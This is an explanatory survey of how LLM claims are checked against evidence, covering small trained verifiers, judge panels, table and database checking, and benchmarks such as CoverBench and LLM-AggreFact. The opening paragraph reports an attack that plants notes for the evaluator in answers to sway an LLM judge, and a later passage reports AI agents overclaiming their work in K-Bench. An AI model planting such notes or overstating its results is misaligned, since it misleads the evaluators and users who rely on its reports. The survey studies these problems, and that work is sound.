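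Text written to influence the judge is a more serious problem. *To Jev or Not to Jev* also tested an attack that adds notes for the evaluator to an answer. It succeeded 23.3% of the time when Jev made a single overall choice, but 4.9% when Jev worked through a checklist. Another decision model, DReX-Max, was almost unaffected. Web pages that a checker retrieves as evidence could contain similar notes.

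### Verifiers that reason before deciding

A reasoning verifier writes out the steps connecting the evidence to the claim before giving a verdict. To train ThinknCheck, Rao and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write reasoning and a verdict for about 30,000 labelled examples. They kept the 24,100 in which the verdict matched the human label and used them to train a small version of Google's Gemma 3 to produce both.

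ThinknCheck scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, while a version trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5%. This gap doesn't show that small verifiers need to reason, because the original MiniCheck, which is smaller and writes no reasoning, scored 74.7% on ten of the same datasets. The verdict-only version also scored 21.7% on SciFact, a set of scientific claims where always giving the same verdict would score 50%. A score that far below chance suggests that something other than the lack of reasoning may have gone wrong, such as a problem with the model's output or labels.

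A model this small has to be trained to reason. Asking the untrained Gemma 3 model to reason step by step lowered its score from 55.7% to 51.4%. Rao and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct verdicts and the right output format. Adding it after the training on written reasoning lowered the score from 78.1% to 74.2%. The model had learned to accept claims that reused the document's wording.

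*HalluGuard* gives a lower estimate of how much training improves a model that can already reason. Its model averaged 75.7%, compared with 73.8% for Qwen3-4B, the model it started from. Most of the gain came from two datasets. The score rose from 68.9% to 80.1% on Wikipedia claims but fell from 64.9% to 61.1% on summaries of long news articles.

Longer reasoning doesn't always make verdicts more accurate. ThinknCheck was most accurate when its reasoning was of medium length. When its reasoning was very short, it tended to accept claims because their words matched the document, and when its reasoning was long, it tended to reject supported claims. The length may not cause these errors, because harder claims may need longer reasoning. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested 16 small judges, found that more reasoning helped in some subjects and hurt in others, even with the same model.

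Do Rosario and Atef found that a higher reasoning setting improved GPT-6 Astra's score only from 73.8% to 74.1%, while the cost rose from $8.93 to $10.70 per 1,000 claims. Even at the higher setting, the model typically used only 21 tokens of reasoning per claim, so this was a weak test of what longer reasoning could do.

### Panels of judges

A panel gives the same claim to several models and combines their verdicts, often by majority vote. Adding models would make the panel much more accurate if their errors were independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers on entailment questions that 100 people had labelled.

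The models often made the same mistakes. Kohli calculated how many independent votes they were worth with this formula:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With r = 0.391, nine judges are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 (1 / 0.391).

| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
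|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

On MNLI, the nine models agreed unanimously on 319 of 1,000 items, and about 9% of those verdicts were wrong. The dataset included many items on which people disagree, so errors may be less common on ordinary claims. Giving more weight to better judges barely helped, because it didn't make the judges more independent of each other.

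In GauntletScore, two decision models judge every claim and its parts, and a frontier model does the same unless both are confident that the evidence supports the claim. GauntletScore starts with even odds that the claim is supported and adjusts them after each answer. Suppose a model answers "supported" four times as often for supported claims as for unsupported ones. That answer raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1, or a probability of 80%. The same answer from a second, independent model with the same record would raise them to 16:1, or 94%. If the second model usually repeats the first one's mistakes, 94% is too high. GauntletScore limits the effect of any one answer and counts evidence from the same origin only once.

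The system scored 1.7 and 2.2 percentage points higher than its two decision models did alone. But on a sample of 2,992 claims, it scored 80.0% and the frontier model alone scored 79.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. The benefit was clearer on the claims that both decision models confidently accepted, which made up 20% of the full test. The verdict was right for 98.7% of these claims, without the cost of calling the frontier model.

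A panel's voting rule has much the same effect as a threshold. GauntletScore, for example, counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree, so it kept more supported claims than the frontier model alone (82.5% vs. 79.7%) but caught fewer unsupported ones (77.5% vs. 79.5%).

### Marking the unsupported words

A verdict on a whole claim doesn't show which words are wrong. Some detectors instead score each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer. If the answer is "The plant closed in 2020 after a fire" and the document differs only in dating the closure to 2021, the detector should mark only "2020". A program can then join neighbouring marked tokens into a phrase, or reject any claim that contains a marked token.

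Training such a detector usually requires answers in which people have marked the unsupported words, as in RAGTruth, the dataset that LLM-AggreFact added. *CORTEX* (2026) looks for unsupported tokens by comparing a language model's internal representations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

Word-level marking works well for wrong names, dates and quantities, but it is harder when the error is in the connection between two facts. If the evidence mentions a fire and a closure but doesn't link them, the only unsupported word in "The plant closed because of a fire" may be "because". To help a checker learn to show its evidence, *InFi-Check* (2026) links each sentence of its training claims to the document sentences that support it.

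### Choosing between a small verifier and a frontier judge

Cost is the clearest argument for a specialised verifier, because an answer may contain dozens of claims and each may need checking against several documents. Do Rosario and Atef gave the same 495 claims to Jev and GPT-6 Astra.

| | Jev 1.13.0 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, averaged over datasets | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Unsupported claims accepted | 23.2% | 14.1% |
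| Supported claims rejected | 18.2% | 26.6% |
| Cost per 1,000 claims | $0.048 | $8.93 |

Jev and GPT-6 Astra were about equally accurate, though the sample was too small to rule out a difference of several points in either direction. GPT-6 Astra cost 187 times as much. Jev was also faster in Li and colleagues' tests across several judging tasks, typically answering in 0.15 seconds, compared with 1.89 seconds for GPT-6 Astra.

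Organisations that handle medical records or legal files may prefer a model they can run on their own computers, because the data stays under their control. A hosted service such as Jev doesn't offer this. Li and colleagues report that the best decision models with publicly available weights now match Jev's accuracy.

An organisation can also train its own verifier for a particular field. *FISCAL* (2025) retrained the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck on synthetic financial claims. On FinDVer, a separate financial test, the retrained model accepted 58.4% of supported claims, up from 45.6%, and its precision improved slightly.

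A frontier judge is more useful when the main goal is to catch unsupported claims. GPT-6 Astra accepted 28 of the 198 unsupported claims, while Jev accepted 46. In Hobbs and Hinson's study, the frontier model caught about 80% of unsupported claims and the two decision models caught about 67%. In both studies the frontier model also rejected more supported claims, so part of its advantage comes from being stricter. A developer could make a decision model stricter by raising its threshold.

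Hard cases are a better reason to pay more. Li and colleagues found that Jev was within about two points of GPT-6 Astra at judging answers against supplied evidence, but 7 to 28 points behind on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where the judge has to work out the answer itself. Long news articles may be another hard case. In Hobbs and Hinson's test, the frontier model scored 75% on summaries of these, compared with 66% to 67% for the decision models, although the full set contained only 57 unsupported claims.

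A developer can combine the two by sending only the uncertain cases to the frontier model. In Li and colleagues' tests on pairs of answers, this was 0.9 points more accurate than using GPT-6 Astra for everything and cost 41% as much. Do Rosario and Atef tried it on claims and reached 74.1% at $2.92 per 1,000 claims, about a third of the cost of GPT-6 Astra alone. But sending the same number of randomly chosen claims to the frontier model worked just as well, and the combined system accepted 19.2% of the unsupported claims.

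## Checking claims about tables, long documents and calculations

Suppose a company's revenue rises from $480 million to $540 million and its operating income rises from $72 million to $86.4 million. A model reads the accounts and writes that the operating margin, which is operating income divided by revenue, rose from 15% to 16%. The accounts support this claim, because 72 / 480 = 0.15 and 86.4 / 540 = 0.16. But neither percentage appears in them, so a verifier that only looks for matching words or numbers would not find support for the claim.

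If the model had written that the margin rose from 15% to 18%, the evidence would contradict the claim. This mistake is easy to make, because dividing the new income by the old revenue gives 18% (86.4 / 480). Both numbers come from the accounts and the division is correct, but the revenue is from the wrong year, which a reader can't see without redoing the calculation.

Longer calculations give a verifier more chances to go wrong. If the verifier gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a ten-step calculation correctly only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

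Complex work also needs more checking, because users can't easily check it themselves. In *K-Bench* (2026), three judges assessed 1,602 runs in which AI agents carried out real scientific requests. The judges could compare what each agent reported with what it had done. The most common fault was overclaiming, found in 31.4% of the assessments. At least one judge found it in 54.4% of the runs, but all three found it in only 12.9%, so judges often disagree about complex work even when they have a record of it.

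### CoverBench

Jacovi and colleagues built CoverBench to test verifiers on claims that require complex reasoning. They drew the examples from nine existing datasets, looking for five sources of complexity: tables and other structured data, long evidence, calculation or counting, expert knowledge, and reasoning in several dependent steps.

| Dataset | Subject | Sources of complexity |
|---|---|---|
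| FinQA | Finance | Tables, calculation, several steps |
| MultiHiertt | Finance | Tables, long evidence, calculation, several steps |
| QRData | Statistics | All five |
| TabFact | Wikipedia | Tables, several steps |
| HybridQA | Wikipedia | Tables, very long evidence |
| Feverous | Wikipedia | Tables, calculation, several steps |
| TACT | Various | Tables, calculation, several steps |
| ContractNLI | Law | Long evidence, expert knowledge |
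| PubMedQA | Biomedicine | Expert knowledge |

Four of the datasets already provided false claims, or yes-or-no answers that could be reversed. The false claims for the other five came from wrong answers by GPT-4o and two smaller models, so they can include errors like the 18% margin.

The process produced about 7,000 examples, and the researchers wanted to keep the hard ones. They showed two models only the claim, without the evidence, and favoured claims that both misjudged. They also favoured examples on which the two models disagreed. Simply choosing examples that models got wrong would have collected bad labels, because a model also appears wrong when its verdict is right and the label is wrong.

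Choosing only claims that both models misjudged removes many that a verifier could get right from memory or from the wording alone. In the PubMedQA examples, claims containing a negation were more often false, and the selection removed this clue. The selection can still include mislabelled claims, because a model that answers them correctly from memory will be marked wrong.

The final set has 733 examples. The evidence averages 3,500 tokens, and 55% of the claims are supported. The researchers inspected ten examples from each dataset and found at most one wrong label in each dataset they kept. They dropped a tenth dataset, SciTab, because it had too many wrong labels, and an eleventh, REVEAL, because converting it to the common format had made it too easy.

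When CoverBench came out in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a macro-F1 of 68.9 when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4o scored 66.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 62.1. Random guessing would score about 50, and the better of two entailment classifiers scored 48.2. Selecting hard examples had lowered scores by 3 to 7 points compared with a random sample.

### Later scores and errors in the benchmark

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, removed duplicates from their sample of CoverBench examples. They judged 27 of the remaining 265 examples (about 10%) ambiguous and corrected the labels of others. At least five of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". They then tested verifiers on the 238 clear examples and on similarly cleaned examples from LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark used for MiniCheck.

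| Verifier | CoverBench, macro-F1 | LLM-AggreFact, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1, with worked examples in the prompt | 75.1 | 85.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, with worked examples | 74.0 | 83.7 |
| ClearCheck, 8 billion parameters | 66.0 | 81.1 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 59.3 | 82.0 |

MiniCheck scored 3.4 points below o1 on LLM-AggreFact, which rarely tests calculation or multi-step reasoning, but 15.8 points below it on CoverBench. A small verifier can therefore score almost as well as a much larger model on simpler claims but much worse on claims that require calculation or several steps.

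Training can close part of this gap. To train ClearCheck, Seo and colleagues had a model extract a fact from a Wikipedia article, ask a question about it and answer the question from another article. They repeated this to build a chain of facts, which the model combined into a claim. To create unsupported examples, they removed some of the articles or changed a detail in the claim. Adding 25,200 examples made this way raised the CoverBench score from 58.5 to 66.0.

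*CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 71.2 on the full benchmark. The system splits each claim into parts and checks them with Gemma 3 27B, an open model small enough to run on one graphics card. This score isn't directly comparable with those of Seo and colleagues, who used a cleaned sample.

Eldifrawi and colleagues also identified 73 CoverBench examples whose evidence they considered outdated or incomplete. They gave three models fresh evidence from a Google search and picked out the examples where all three contradicted the benchmark's label. Removing these raised their system's accuracy from 72.9% to 81%. But the number of correct verdicts was about 534 both before and after the removal (72.9% of 733 examples and 81% of 660), so almost all of the improvement came from removing examples the system had got wrong.

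The 73 examples are also not necessarily label errors, because CoverBench tests whether claims are faithful to the supplied evidence. An old annual report still supports an accurate claim about its contents after newer figures appear.

### Reading a table

TabFact, from 2020, was one of the first large tests of claims about tables. Its claims are about Wikipedia tables, and checking them requires operations such as comparing, counting and averaging. PASTA, a 2022 model trained on 1.2 million pairs of sentences and tables, reached 85.6% accuracy on TabFact, while people reached 92.1%. SciTab, from 2023, uses claims from scientific papers and allows three verdicts. GPT-4 scored a macro-F1 of 0.65 on SciTab. Jacovi and colleagues dropped the dataset because of wrong labels, which probably lower every score.

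A verifier has to choose the right cells before it can calculate anything. *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (Saha, Lakshmanan and Ng, 2026) gives an example from a mining company's sustainability report. The claim is that reused or recycled water made up 55.82% of all operational water use across all years. The table covers seven years and has one block of rows for all operations and another for mining operations. Both blocks have the same figures for recycled water but different figures for total water use.

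| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Total recycled water / total water use, all operations | 55.82% |
| Total recycled water / total water use, mining operations only | 74.81% |
| Average of the seven yearly percentages, all operations | 55.76% |

Only the first calculation matches the claim. The second uses the wrong block. The third uses the right rows but gives every year equal weight, even though the company's water use varied from year to year. A verifier that made this mistake and required an exact match would reject a supported claim.

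Saha and colleagues' system divides this work among three agents, each a language model with its own instructions. A planner lists the rows and operations needed, an executor does the calculation, and a verifier checks the result. The executor can trigger a new plan, and the verifier can send the calculation back.

In the paper's example, the executor correctly adds up the recycled water to 1,099,107 megalitres, but the next line gives the sum as 1,999,107. Dividing that by total water use would give an impossible share of 101.5%, but the line ends with 55.82%. Whoever made the error, the example shows that a verdict can be right even when the calculation printed beside it is wrong.

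The benefit of using several agents depended on which model did the final check. The table shows macro-F1 on SciTab.

| Model | One model, reasoning step by step | Three agents, same model | Three agents, 20-billion-parameter verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Llama 8B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Qwen 235B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The two smallest models did worse when they filled all three roles and improved only when a larger model checked their work. The study didn't report how well that larger model performed alone, so the gains may come more from its ability than from the division of labour. The largest model did slightly better without the other agents. Mistral 7B took 4 minutes to check 300 SciTab claims by itself and 110 minutes as part of the three-agent system.

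Saha and colleagues found that the 20-billion-parameter verifier was often too strict. One claim from a financial report was that franchising revenue rose by 40.6% despite inflation and "intense competition from various sectors". The evidence confirmed the increase and mentioned inflation, but not the competition. The verifier rejected the claim, which Saha and colleagues count as an error because the main point was correct. The rejection would be right under the standard of Rashkin and colleagues, which requires evidence for all of the information in a statement. Some of the apparent strictness therefore comes from a disagreement about what counts as support.

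Scientific papers also present results in figures, which are harder to check. In *SciTrue* (2026), every model tested did worse on figures than on tables, by 1.8 to 14.4 points. Claude Fable 5 had the smallest gap and an F1 score of 86.3 on the development set. The test items came in pairs, and Claude Fable 5 judged both items correctly in 74.4% of them. Combining models and using the pairing raised this to 93.5%, but someone checking an ordinary paper has no such pairs.

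### Checking a chain of reasoning step by step

When a model writes out its reasoning, a verifier can check each step separately. The explanation for the incorrect margin might read: "Operating income was $86.4 million. Revenue was $480 million. The new margin was therefore 18%." The verifier needs to check the first two sentences against the accounts and whether the third follows from them. A verifier that checks the numbers but not which year they belong to might accept all three sentences, because $480 million appears in the accounts as the previous year's revenue.

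Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, introduced REVEAL, a dataset for testing verifiers on step-by-step reasoning. It contains 1,002 answers, totalling 3,360 steps, that three language models wrote in response to 704 questions. Annotators first labelled whether each step stated a fact, drew an inference or did both. They then checked facts against up to three Wikipedia paragraphs per step, and inferences against the question and the preceding steps.

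The annotators judged factual steps and inferences separately. One answer gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The inference is valid even though the figure for Texas is wrong. The answer as a whole fails because a chain of reasoning counts as correct only if all its factual steps have support and all its inferences are valid.

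Only 200 of the 1,002 answers met this standard. A factual step lacked full support in 77.3% of the answers, while 18.5% contained an invalid inference. But steps often lacked support because the search was poor or the evidence needed further reasoning. In a sample of 40 unsupported steps, 21 were true.

Verifiers had the opposite weakness and judged facts better than inferences. The entailment classifier from *TRUE* had the highest macro-F1 on facts, at 88.4, but scored only 47.3 on inferences. Google's PaLM 2 did best on inferences, with 77.6. The general language models tended to accept inferences whether or not they were valid.

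The researchers also compared having the verifier give a single verdict on the whole answer with having it judge every step and reject the answer if any step failed.

| Verifier | Single verdict, macro-F1 | Step by step, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-UL2 | 41.5 | 54.4 |
| Flan-PaLM | 39.4 | 58.1 |
| GPT-3 | 35.6 | 71.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 61.9 | 76.4 |

Checking each step helped every model. About 80% of the answers were incorrect, so a verifier that rejected every answer would have scored about 44. Three of the four models scored lower than that when they gave a single verdict. These models date from 2022 and 2023, and newer models that reason before deciding may already check the steps without a separate procedure.

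### Claims about whole databases

The tables discussed so far fit into a model's input, but many public statistics are based on data that doesn't. A claim about a city's murder rate, for example, may rest on a file with a row for every recorded crime. *CLAIMDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tests verifiers on claims about 80 real databases on subjects such as schools, crime, health and sport. The average claim concerns a database with 11 tables and 4.6 million records. Written out as text, a database of that size would take about 110 million tokens, while the long-context models the paper uses for comparison can read 1 to 2 million.

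The researchers built the dataset in four steps:

1. They started with about 11,000 questions from BIRD, an existing benchmark. Each question comes with a query that answers it, written in SQL, the standard language for querying databases.
2. They kept about 6,500 questions whose queries combine a lot of data, for example by sorting records, computing an average or joining at least three tables.
3. They ran each query and gave the answer to GPT-5, which wrote claims that the answer supports or contradicts. It also wrote claims that the database can't settle.
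4. Three models from other developers reviewed every claim, and a single objection was enough to remove it. This removed about 14% of the claims.

This produced 53,368 claims. The databases support 12,855 of them, contradict 16,529 and leave 23,984 undecided. The tests used about 1,000 claims, divided evenly among the three verdicts, and each model could run up to 20 SQL queries per claim. The table shows the accuracy of seven of the 30 models, overall and on each kind of claim.

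| Model | Overall | Supported | Contradicted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7% | 75.4% | 95.2% | 77.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 79.6% | 95.2% | 68.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1% | 79.9% | 93.4% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 74.0% | 66.9% | 68.8% | 86.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1% | 30.6% | 31.1% | 94.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.5% | 57.7% | 65.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 41.6% | 16.5% | 12.4% | 95.2% |

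Seventeen of the 30 models scored below 55%. They were all small open models or the cheaper versions of commercial ones, so the results don't show what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

The models made opposite errors with the verdict "not enough information". GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never gave it when the database could settle the claim, but they often gave a definite verdict when it couldn't. Qwen3 8B answered "not enough information" for most of the claims, including ones it could have settled with the right query. GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial model, overused that verdict more than Qwen3 8B did, which doesn't fit Theologitis and colleagues' description of this as a difference between commercial and open models.

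A verifier that keeps answering "not enough information" is obviously unhelpful, but users are less likely to notice a definite verdict on a question the data can't answer, because it looks like any other verdict.

However, the undecided claims are somewhat artificial. In the tests, a third of them are opinions, such as which of four towns has the most nurturing schools, and another third are about imaginary situations. A good splitter would remove many of these before verification. The remaining third are the most realistic because they concern facts the database doesn't record, such as how many families in a town homeschool their children.

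The labels can also be wrong if the original question and query don't match. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which five Californian cities have the lowest enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the "supported" claim is about grades K–12, which include kindergarten. The label is right only if the same five cities have the lowest enrolment when kindergarten is included.

GPT-5 mini scored 36.7% without access to the databases, close to the 33% expected from guessing, so it couldn't rely on memory. With access, 93% of its queries ran and returned results, as did 99% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. Most of their errors therefore came from valid queries that requested the wrong information. The best models typically ran four to eight queries per claim. Longer sessions tended to go worse, partly because one careless query can return hundreds of thousands of tokens.

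### Reading the evidence or running a program

A verifier can read a small table and do the arithmetic itself, or write a program that does it. For the margin claim, the program could be a short SQL query:

```sql
SELECT year, operating_income / revenue AS margin
FROM results
ORDER BY year;
```

The query returns 0.15 and 0.16, which support the claim that the margin rose from 15% to 16%. The same query would work just as well on a table with a million rows.

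| | Reading the evidence | Running a program |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Limited by the model's input | Millions of records |
| Arithmetic | The model may make a mistake | Reliable if the formula is right |
| Choosing the data | Can use headings, footnotes and nearby text | Depends on naming the right tables and columns |
| Missing values | The model may notice a gap | The program may skip them without warning |
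| Checking the work | The explanation may not match the calculation | A reviewer can inspect the program and run it again |

A program can run without an error and still calculate the wrong quantity. If it divided each year's income by the previous year's revenue, it would return 18% and appear just as reliable. A reviewer can find this mistake more easily by reading the program than by reading a long written explanation.

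Missing values can easily go unnoticed. Suppose a database lists 12 shops but has no sales figures for three of them. SQL's average function ignores missing values, so it returns the average for the other nine. A claim about all 12 shops may then look supported when the right verdict is "not enough information". The verifier should count the missing values before relying on the average. The databases in ClaimDB contain such gaps, along with inconsistent formatting.

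Programs are also less suited to tables designed for human readers. In the mining company's report, a program that searched for "Operational water use" would find two rows, and only the headings above them show which one covers all operations. It is probably best to have a model read such a table and select the cells, then have a program do the calculation.

For long reports full of numbers, a program can also trace each number to its source. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) does this for papers written by AI research agents, where a number may be real but reported for the wrong result. Its checker compares the words around a number in the paper with the words around possible matches in the agent's files, and certifies the numbers it can trace.

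Besides precision and recall, the study measures coverage, the share of all claims that the checker certifies. If a paper makes 100 numerical claims and the checker certifies 50, coverage is 50%, and someone still has to check the other 50. As with a web search, failing to find a number's source doesn't prove that the number is wrong.

### Claims about whole books

A verifier has to read a novel to check whether a character succeeds at something, because no simple program can calculate the answer. The relevant events may be hundreds of pages apart. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced NoCha, a test made of pairs of true and false claims about recently published novels. Earlier tests of long inputs often hid one sentence in a long text and asked the model to find it. In NoCha, the largest group of pairs requires information from across the whole book.

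People who had read the books wrote pairs of similar claims, one true and one false. One claim is that a character, despite her skills, can't work out what kind of portal a key opens. To confirm this, a verifier has to follow her attempts and check that she doesn't succeed later. Some verifiers score each passage of a long document separately and keep the highest score. That wouldn't work here, because no single passage shows that she never succeeds.

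NoCha pairs each true claim with a false one and gives a model credit only if it judges both correctly, so that a model can't benefit from a tendency to answer "true" or "false". A model that always answers "true" gets half of the claims right but scores 0% on pairs, and random guessing scores 25%.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* tests models on 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 novels and reports that people found the task easy. GPT-4o did best of the ten models tested in 2024, judging both claims correctly in 55.8% of pairs. It therefore judged between 55.8% and 77.9% of the individual claims correctly, depending on how often it got just one claim in a pair right. No open model did better than chance on pairs. Models did much better on pairs that depended on a single sentence. These results are now more than two years old and are weak evidence about current models.

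Writing such claims by hand is slow because the writers have to read the books first, so *CLIPPER* (2025) trained models on claims that a language model had generated. Its own test has 1,000 pairs about 53 books, half about single chapters and half about whole books. These claims are much easier than those in NoCha, whose longest book has about 336,000 tokens, so the study also used NoCha to test whether the training helped with harder claims.

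### Claims that need expert knowledge

Sometimes a verifier has all the evidence but can't interpret it as experts would. *CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) tests this with decisions from ClinGen, a project in which experts assess research on genes and disease. Models receive a scientific paper, a genetic variant, a disease and a criterion, and must decide whether the paper meets the criterion.

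One criterion requires well-established laboratory studies showing that a genetic variant doesn't damage a protein's function. A paper may report that the protein worked normally, but the verifier still has to decide whether the experiment is good enough to meet the criterion. Expert panels set detailed rules for this, which vary between diseases. The models received the relevant rules along with the paper.

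GPT-4o had the highest F1 score of the eight models, at 0.634, but a verifier that always answered "met" would have scored about 0.61, because the papers met the criterion in 43% of cases. GPT-4o correctly classified 80% of the cases in which the paper met the criterion but only 44% of those in which it didn't, for a balanced accuracy of 62%. GPT-4o mini had a lower F1 score but a balanced accuracy of 63%.

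Several models answered "met" about two-thirds of the time. A model that doesn't apply the standard strictly may count a paper as support because it discusses the right variant and reports a relevant experiment. Adding ten worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's F1 score only to 0.657, and 20 or 30 examples gave lower scores. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.629 without examples, so reasoning at length didn't solve the problem either. Newer models have since replaced all eight.

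A model could also reach a correct decision by reading the paper differently from the experts. In a related task, the models chose which criterion a paper met and explained why. Queen and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare the explanations for correct choices with those of the experts. GPT-4o's explanations matched the experts' in 49% of cases without worked examples and 70% with 30 examples. These rates are approximate because the judge's decisions had an F1 score of only 0.744 against a manual review. An explanation that differs from the experts' may also still be valid.

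## Testing the verifier

A verifier's test score depends partly on which claims the researchers chose, how the errors got into them and how carefully people labelled the claims.

### LLM-AggreFact

Most of the scores for trained verifiers come from LLM-AggreFact. Each example has one or more documents, a claim, and a human label marking the claim as supported or unsupported by the documents. *MiniCheck*, which introduced the benchmark, drops the separate "contradicted" label because contradictions are rare in the data. Language models wrote most of the claims, and nobody deliberately added errors to them.

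The table describes the 29,320 test claims. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, which had the highest average on the public leaderboard when Hobbs and Hinson checked it on 15 November 2026.

| Dataset | Source of the claims | Claims | Unsupported | nimble-v4-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Summaries of news articles | 558 | 10% | 67.6% |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 558 | 49% | 78.6% |
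| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% | 73.3% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of meetings | 772 | 19% | 82.4% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences written by people | 358 | 69% | 87.1% |
| REVEAL | Steps in written reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 89.0% |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 27% | 75.9% |
| FactCheck-GPT | Model answers already split into claims | 1,566 | 76% | 80.2% |
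| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 60.4% |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 41% | 89.0% |
| RAGTruth | Answers, summaries and business descriptions | 16,371 | 8% | 90.5% |

A verifier's overall score is the unweighted average of its eleven balanced accuracies. In mid-November, the five best published averages were between 78.5% and 79.5%. The top five were nimble-v4-max, Clef, Jev and two other decision models, Perplexity's Decider v1.2 (78.7%) and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5%).

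Every dataset counts equally, so a few claims in a small dataset have a large effect on the overall score. AggreFact-CNN has 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more of them raises the overall score by 0.08 points (100 / 57 / 2 / 11). Catching one more in RAGTruth raises it by about one twenty-second as much. GauntletScore, which combines three models, leads nimble-v4-max by 0.06 points, less than the effect of one unsupported AggreFact-CNN claim.

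Many of the claims also don't make sense on their own. *MiniCheck* used GPT-4 to add missing context to claims, which changed 57% of those in LFQA and 47% of those in ExpertQA. The rewriting left GPT-4's average score unchanged and lowered the best MiniCheck model's by 0.6 points. A verifier can often work out what a pronoun refers to when it has the right document, but a system that has to search for the document first can't rely on this. LLM-AggreFact doesn't test this search step.

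The test labels are public, so any model on the leaderboard may have seen them during training. Hobbs and Hinson could not rule this out for the models in their own system.

### Natural and inserted errors

Researchers obtain unsupported claims for a test in two main ways. They can collect a model's ordinary outputs and have people find the errors, or they can insert errors into correct text. Inserting errors takes little work and requires no separate labeling, because someone who changes a year from 2020 to 2021 already knows that the new claim is wrong. But inserted errors may not resemble the mistakes that models make.

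*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses the first method. Six models from 2023 produced 17,790 answers to the same 2,965 tasks, which involved answering everyday questions from three retrieved passages, describing restaurants and bars from a database entry and customer reviews, and summarising news. Annotators marked each unsupported phrase and gave it one of four labels, based on whether it conflicted with the source or added something to it, and whether the fault was evident or subtle.

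In one example, the source recommends a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that weeks 24 to 30 give the best pictures. The model wrote that weeks 20 to 32 give the best pictures. That range is in the source, but the model attached it to the wrong statement. Someone inserting errors by swapping dates and names would be unlikely to produce this one.

The annotators found at least one unsupported phrase in 43% of the answers. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 66% for Mistral 7B, so natural errors also depend heavily on the model. A verifier that catches most of Mistral 7B's mistakes may do worse on the rarer mistakes of a stronger model.

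Belikova and Rykov describe "semi-natural" errors, a category between natural and synthetic, which models make under conditions designed to cause them. In PsiloQA, for example, models answer questions without the text they need. In fully synthetic sets, researchers control the errors. For HaluEval, a model wrote hallucinated answers, which were then filtered, and for FAVA-Bench, factual errors of chosen types were inserted. These sets can include enough examples of every error type, but a verifier may learn to recognise how the errors were made.

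FaithBench contains 75 articles, each summarized by ten language models. The errors in the summaries occurred naturally, but the benchmark includes only articles whose summaries had caused the most disagreement among automatic detectors. When FaithBench appeared, the best detector had a balanced accuracy of only about 60% on it.

That figure is a poor guide to performance on ordinary summaries. If two detectors disagree about every summary in a set, exactly one is right each time, so their accuracies on that set average 50%, however good they are on other summaries. FaithBench is still useful for comparing new verifiers on hard cases. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) reports a balanced accuracy of 84.0% for OpenAI's o3-mini at its high reasoning setting, with a prompting method called FaithJudge. A majority vote of three other models reached 80.7%.

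### Wrong and ambiguous labels

Human labels contain mistakes, and some claims have no clearly right label. Seo and colleagues measured how much this affects comparisons between verifiers. They drew on 14 benchmarks: the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact, SciFact (scientific claims), HoVer (multi-step claims), and CoverBench (claims that need complex reasoning). They used a language model to filter out claims that looked impossible to verify, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", and balanced the two labels, leaving 1,749 examples.

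Rechecking every label by hand would have taken too long, so they used models to find the suspicious ones:

1. Four language models judged every example and explained their verdicts. In 40% of the examples, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
2. Three LLM judges assessed the explanations. One checked that the explanation covered every part of the claim, one that the verdict followed from the explanation, and one that each step was sound. The researchers kept an example only if all three approved. This left 344.
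3. Two of the researchers read each of the 344 and answered two questions: whether the model's reasoning was correct, and whether anything about the case was debatable.
4. They reviewed their disagreements a second time to separate slips from real differences of opinion.

When neither reader saw anything debatable, they counted the original label as wrong if both agreed with the model, and counted a model error if both rejected its reasoning. They classed everything else as ambiguous. They found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and 68 model errors. Each example took about four minutes to read, so the two readers needed roughly 46 hours combined for the 344 examples, compared with 233 hours for the full set.

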